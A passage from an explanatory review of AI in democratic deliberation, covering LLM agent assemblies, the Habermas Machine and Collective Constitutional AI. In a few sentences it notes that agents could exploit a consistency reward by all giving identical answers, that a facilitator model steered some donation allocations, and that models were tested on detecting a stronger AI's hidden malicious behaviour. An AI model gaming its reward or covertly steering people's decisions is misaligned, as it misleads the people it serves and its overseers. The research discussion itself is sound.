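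The personas also gave rare views too much weight. In the Swiss healthcare assembly, one cluster contained only one person out of 56, but that person's outlook got one of the five seats. This may partly explain why the starting spread exceeded the human level. These personas didn't restore the human pattern in the trial, but a fairer test would start agents from individual participants' answers and leave them free to change their positions. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* describes a related project that models agents on the profiles of real assembly members to see whether the agents can supply missing perspectives.

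### Whether models can deliberate

For Flechtner, a group counts as deliberating only if it has good discussion, a gain in the index and diversity. He limits his conclusion to off-the-shelf systems available at the time, used with ordinary prompts, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested.

Diversity is an odd test of a capacity because it depends on who is in the group. Five like-minded neighbors could listen to one another carefully and still fail that test. The low spread among five copies of a model is strong evidence that they are a poor substitute for a public, which is enough to undermine most claims about simulated assemblies. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model can respond to reasons.

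Low diversity also makes the index harder to interpret, because participants who think alike tend to score well from the start and have less room to improve. Flechtner suggests that models may start with the meta-consensus that people have to build. If so, one would expect a small gain even from models that reason well.

A study that Flechtner cites avoids this problem by comparing the survey answers of 54 models, given without any discussion, with those of 526 people who had deliberated. The models averaged 0.18 on the index and the people 0.34. But the people consistently outperformed only 23 of the models, and the other 31 did about as well.

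As in the Korean comparison, the sessions were also very different. The agents' printed instructions contain no briefing materials, and nobody moderated their two rounds of talk. Niemeyer and colleagues found that the biggest influence on the index was group building, in which participants start with activities such as agreeing on their own rules for the discussion. Veri and Niemeyer found that extra time helped when combined with group building, but not by itself. The people in the human benchmark therefore had help that the agents didn't, although nobody knows whether models would benefit from it.

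There is also evidence that models can learn from discussion. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed four kinds of problem, including forecasting and detecting a stronger AI agent's hidden malicious behavior. Discussion improved their collective judgment more than combining their separate answers did, and the individual models' judgments improved too. The paper attributes this to using models from different families. All four tasks had a standard for checking the answers, and Flechtner argues that success on such tasks needn't carry over to questions of value. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that models can't deliberate.

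Many defenders of AI-supported deliberation don't rely on models deliberating by themselves. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* bases its argument on a system that drafts statements of common ground for human groups. Low and colleagues let agents deliberate on people's behalf because people have limited time and attention. However, they describe the resulting alignment problems as poorly understood. Flechtner accepts uses such as translation, summaries and prompts for reflection, provided that people still decide what counts as a good reason.

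Those more modest uses need testing too. In Google DeepMind's *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three decided how to divide real donations among charities. Having a model facilitate the discussion didn't significantly improve the groups' results, and the model steered some of the allocations.

### Why agents spread out here but agree in debates

Discussion usually brought models to the same verdict in the Reddit debates but left them slightly further apart in DelibSim. The results differ partly because the two experiments measured different things. A Reddit verdict is one choice out of five, while DelibSim's measure of spread covers every rating and ranking in a long survey. Five agents could all come to favor keeping a bridge while their ratings of thirty statements about it diverged. The DelibSim transcripts are consistent with this, since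 the agents rarely defended incompatible positions and mostly elaborated different aspects of a shared one.

The Reddit debates and DelibSim also started from different levels of agreement. In the Reddit debates, the models' opening verdicts often differed, so they had room to converge. The DelibSim agents gave similar answers from the start, so they had more room to diverge than to converge. When personas made them start far apart, their agreement on considerations rose.

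The rules about agreement matter less than one might expect. *Learning to Negotiate* rewards agreement, while DelibSim's detailed instruction tells agents not to "seek premature consensus". But the spread grew slightly more under DelibSim's short instruction, which omits that line.

People don't always converge when they deliberate, either. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) compared people who deliberated with control groups who didn't. The variance of opinions consistently fell in the control groups, but in the deliberating groups it fell on some issues and rose on others. So a small increase in spread is not by itself a sign of failure. Which arguments people respond to may be a better sign of deliberation. In one event with 617 participants, the support that speakers expressed for a position predicted how their group's opinion would shift, and the link was stronger when they justified the position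 well.

Flechtner suggests training models to build meta-consensus by rewarding consistency between considerations and preferences across several perspectives. This would suit divisive questions better than a reward for agreement, because agents could keep their different conclusions. But a reward based on this consistency alone would be easy to exploit, since agents could earn the maximum by all giving the same answers. Developers would also have to reward the agents for staying as diverse as the people they are meant to represent.

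## Consensus built from people's own views

Errors in simulating citizens arise largely at the first step, when a model has to guess what people think. Researchers can avoid this guesswork by asking people for their opinions and using a model only to look for agreement among them. The same people can then say whether they accept the result.

### Ranking statements by predicted approval

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built at DeepMind and tested with 3,211 people in the UK. Working in groups of four or five, each person wrote a short opinion on questions such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, used these opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might endorse. A reward model then used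 each person's opinion to predict how strongly they would agree with each draft. The system combined the predictions into one score per draft and showed the group the draft with the highest score.

The rule for combining them is a social welfare function, which economists use to turn individual benefits into a measure of how well a whole group is doing. If u is each person's predicted approval and n is the number of people, the score is:

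W = [(1/n) × sum of u^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how heavily the rule penalizes inequality. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average. As α rises, low approvals count for more, and W approaches the approval of the least satisfied person. This limit is called Rawlsian because Rawls argued for judging arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the rule uses the nth root of the product of the approvals instead. This root ranks options exactly as the product in Levine and colleagues' virtual bargaining does.

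Suppose Ann and Ben think speed limits are mostly fine and Cara wants them lower. The approvals below, out of 7, are invented:

| Draft | Ann | Ben | Cara | Average | Root of product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current limits | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 2 |
| Keep most limits, but lower them near schools | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4 |

The average selects the first draft, and the other two rules select the second.

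Bakker and colleagues compared several rules and found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest one. This is probably because the system can only choose among the drafts it has. If all 16 are already compromises, every rule will pick a draft like the one in the second row.

Groups preferred the winning statements to those of a Chinchilla model that was only prompted in more than 70% of comparisons, excluding ties. In another test, people rated the statements alongside opinions written by others in their group, and they rated their favorite statement above their favorite opinion just over 65% of the time. This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because people had written the opinions to explain their own views, not to speak for the group. On questions that had divided a group, a statement won at least mild agreement from every member 41% of the time.

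In the most useful test of representation, the system left out one or two of the five opinions when writing some statements, without telling the participants. The people left out rated their agreement about half a point lower on the seven-point scale than the others did, but rated the writing about as highly. So the statements depended on what these particular people had said, and weren't just agreeable text. A panel of invented personas can't pass this test, because no real person's opinion goes into it.

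### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the system further in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* and named it after Habermas. They replaced the welfare function with a simulated election, in which the reward model predicts how each person would rank the drafts and a voting rule picks the winner. Members of the team explain in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* that rankings avoid comparing one person's rating of 6 with another's and give people less reason to exaggerate.

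In the new system, each person also privately writes a critique of the winning statement after the group votes on the first drafts. The model then revises the statement, and the group votes again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The participants never talk to one another, a format that professional mediators call caucus mediation.

The experiments had 5,734 participants. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers put people in 75 groups of six and made one person in each group the mediator. The mediators received some training and were offered a generous bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The mediators were amateurs. Their statements were also shorter, averaging 105 words to the machine's 126, but people still agreed more with the machine's statements after the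 researchers adjusted for length.

People's own positions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the proportion with everyone on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. The score didn't change in a control condition where people read and rated one another's opinions but saw no group statement. The same convergence appeared when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that it comes from the procedure and doesn't require an AI.

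To test whether the machine favored majorities, the researchers converted the texts into numerical representations and estimated how much each side's opinions had influenced the statements. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques, which was slightly more than their share. Despite this added influence, people moved toward the majority position overall. In rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time, and the minority grew 20% to 26% of the time.

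Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website. For a better sample, the Sortition Foundation, which recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. They met online for three weekly hours in 2023 and discussed nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
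|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is good for the first two and marginal for the rest, and views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that the shifts followed any slant in the machine's statements. But the assembly had no experts and no period for gathering facts, so it tested only the discussion phase of a real assembly.

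### Objections to machine mediation

In a letter to *Science*, the political theorists Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg questioned why people liked the statements. According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the system because they misunderstood design choices, such as its ranking method, and thought it was more objective than it is. Participants did know that an algorithm wrote the group statements. Researchers could test the objection by showing people the same statement under a human's name and under a machine's.

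Another objection is to the goal of maximizing agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe's argument that a system built for this goal may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas never proposed steering discussion toward consensus. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, also examines the idea of democracy built into the machine's design. Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, saying that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement". This is a reasonable defense of some statements, but the system selects for endorsement, and people may also endorse a vague statement. In a later paper, the team concedes that in large groups this might lead to short, bland statements.

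Critics also object that people lose something by not meeting. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. The team accepts that its format does little to build trust or empathy, but replies that nobody yet knows whether people need these to write a good proposal or stick to it. In the team's surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

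*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when AI facilitated it, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. A panel that loses its skeptics no longer represents the public, even if the AI treats the remaining participants fairly.

Other researchers are looking for voting rules that guarantee minorities some influence and let them avoid the statements they dislike most, much as Dong and colleagues' vetoes do (*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, 2026). They also examine whether a sample of 16 drafts is large enough when the number of possible statements is practically unlimited.

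### Public votes on principles

People can influence a model's general behavior by choosing the principles it uses to compare answers, whereas a statement about speed limits that five people accept would still have to be turned into training data. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 1,002 American adults choose such principles. The group was selected to match the population on age, gender, income and region, but the researchers screened out people who had never read or talked about generative AI.

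Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275, mostly by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive remarks. They also dropped suggestions that couldn't be put into effect through a list of principles, such as having AI report illegal activity.

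Polis sorts people into opinion groups by their voting patterns, and here it found two. Huang and colleagues then scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus":

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Suppose 95% of group A and 50% of group B support a statement, and group A is twice as large. Overall support is 80%, but the score is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The statement would fail because the effective cutoff was 0.723, equivalent to roughly 85% support in each group. The researchers chose that cutoff so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the list Anthropic was already using, so the cutoff has no democratic basis of its own.

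This rule lets each group block a principle but doesn't help either group add one that the other dislikes. Among the statements that failed for lack of overall support were "AI should not give advice" and a demand that developers not train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The training gives the model no indication that some people held these views. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of keeping every statement and giving more weight to those with wider support. The rule also protects only the groups that Polis detects. Because there are just two, a small minority within either one cannot block a principle.

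The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. About half the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's list, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Some principles can conflict, such as one that favors the answer most likely to go along with questions "without filter" and another that favors the answer that least encourages unlawful acts. Nobody asked the public which should take priority, so the choice is left to the model.

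To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their list of principles:

| Test | Public's principles | Anthropic's principles |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | |
| Helpfulness, relative rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, relative rating | 0 | 22 |

The difference in helpfulness is well within the noise, and the difference in harmlessness is barely significant. A 22-point gap on this scale means raters would choose the Anthropic version about 53% of the time.

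A further test compared the models' answers with American opinion polls. The model trained on the public's principles matched the public's opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every political group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, as people who had asked for an impartial chatbot might want. The values people want an AI to follow can differ from their own opinions, so even a panel of simulated citizens that reproduced every opinion poll perfectly would not show how people want a model to behave.

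Huang and colleagues had no direct way to check whether the model followed its principles. Their participants also voted without discussion, and the researchers suggest adding deliberation in future. Still, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues, the public can read and debate a written list, which is hard to do with thousands of separate choices by crowdworkers.

### Recovering the reasons behind a choice

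Developers have large collections of human preference pairs, which might contain principles that nobody has written down. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a way to extract them. A model generates principles that could explain the choice in each pair. The system groups similar principles, then keeps the ones that best allow a model to reproduce the original choices.

An annotator's choice between two answers can have many explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In both answers, the assistant politely says it doesn't understand, and the annotator preferred the longer one. A model trained on that choice alone might learn to favor detail. But the annotator wrote that the shorter answer seemed snarky and dismissive because it asked the user to rephrase "in English".

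Bell and colleagues therefore start from reasons that annotators wrote. A model rewrites each reason as a general principle, and the system groups similar principles, summarizes each group and keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. They add a second source, in which people described, before using any model, the values they want AI to follow. These descriptions matter because annotators rarely comment on dangers that a well-behaved model seldom produces. For this second source, the grouping method is meant to give each body of opinion a share of the principles proportional to its size.

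Survey respondents strongly preferred the resulting list to one from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, both for their own use and for governing AI in general. They also found it more morally grounded and more pluralistic. Because the new list drew on both written reasons and general values, the preference doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. Models trained on the two lists hardly differed on benchmarks, though the one trained on the new list put more emphasis on ethics and safety.

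Most existing preference data doesn't include written reasons for people's choices. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar et al., 2026) uses a debate among models to generate possible reasons. Agents with different personas argue over why someone might have preferred one answer to the other, and the system turns their competing explanations into principles. On two collections of human preferences about creative work, these principles predicted people's choices better on average than principles from simpler methods did, and better than prompting a model to deliberate.

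Explaining people's choices is a more modest job than deciding what is right, and it suits agents better. People have already made the choice, so a bad explanation will tend to fail when the system uses it to predict other choices. The check is incomplete, because if snarky answers also tend to be short, "prefer detail" and "don't be dismissive" will predict many of the same choices, and a debate can't reveal which one the annotator had in mind. Kingslin and colleagues also report that annotators preferred their lists of principles, but those annotators were language models, whereas Bell and colleagues asked people.

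A model can also use human choices to repair a principle. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), a model receives a principle along with comparisons where the principle doesn't match the human choice and others where it does. The model then adds conditions or exceptions to the principle to correct the mismatches while keeping the existing matches.

### What people's input costs and what it supports

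These methods cost more than a panel of models. Bakker and colleagues spent about £46,000 on their study and paid participants about £15 an hour. At that rate, five people who spend 15 minutes on a question cost £18.75. Asking one such group about each of the 1,100 dilemmas in *Learning to Negotiate* would cost about £21,000 in pay, before recruitment and computing. For large datasets, it is cheaper still to have people choose principles, because they choose them once and a model can then apply them to any number of answers.

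The methods support different claims about whom the result represents:

| Method | What people supply | What a developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Opinions, critiques and votes on each question | These few people accept this statement |
| Collective Constitutional AI | General rules and votes on them | Both opinion groups in a US sample broadly support each rule |
| Bell and colleagues | Choices, reasons and statements of values | The principles draw on reasons and values that people wrote down |
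| *Democratic ICAI* | Choices only | The principles help to predict those choices |
| Panel of invented personas | Nothing about the question | These models agree under these instructions |

Even the strongest of these claims is limited by who took part. Five people can't represent a country, and another five might accept a different statement. Annotators are rarely representative of the public either. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, propose choosing them by a lottery with quotas, as organizers do for a citizens' assembly. A developer could train only on that panel's preferences, or keep every annotator's preferences and adjust how much each counts.

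Limited time and attention make deliberation harder in larger groups. Low and colleagues responded to these limits by letting agents deliberate for people. The Habermas Machine team instead suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then repeating the process with groups of ten tables. People could inspect the statements at every level, so it would be easier to see where an objection had disappeared.

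Discussion among models could save people some of this work. Agents could criticize a draft statement before the group sees it, so that people spend their 15 minutes on a version without obvious flaws. A human mediator could use a model's drafts as a starting point, as the Habermas Machine team proposes. Agents could be most useful with a list like the public's 75 principles. They could apply it to thousands of cases and report those where two principles conflict, such as a blunt question about something illegal. The developer could then ask the people who wrote the principles which one should take priority in each case.
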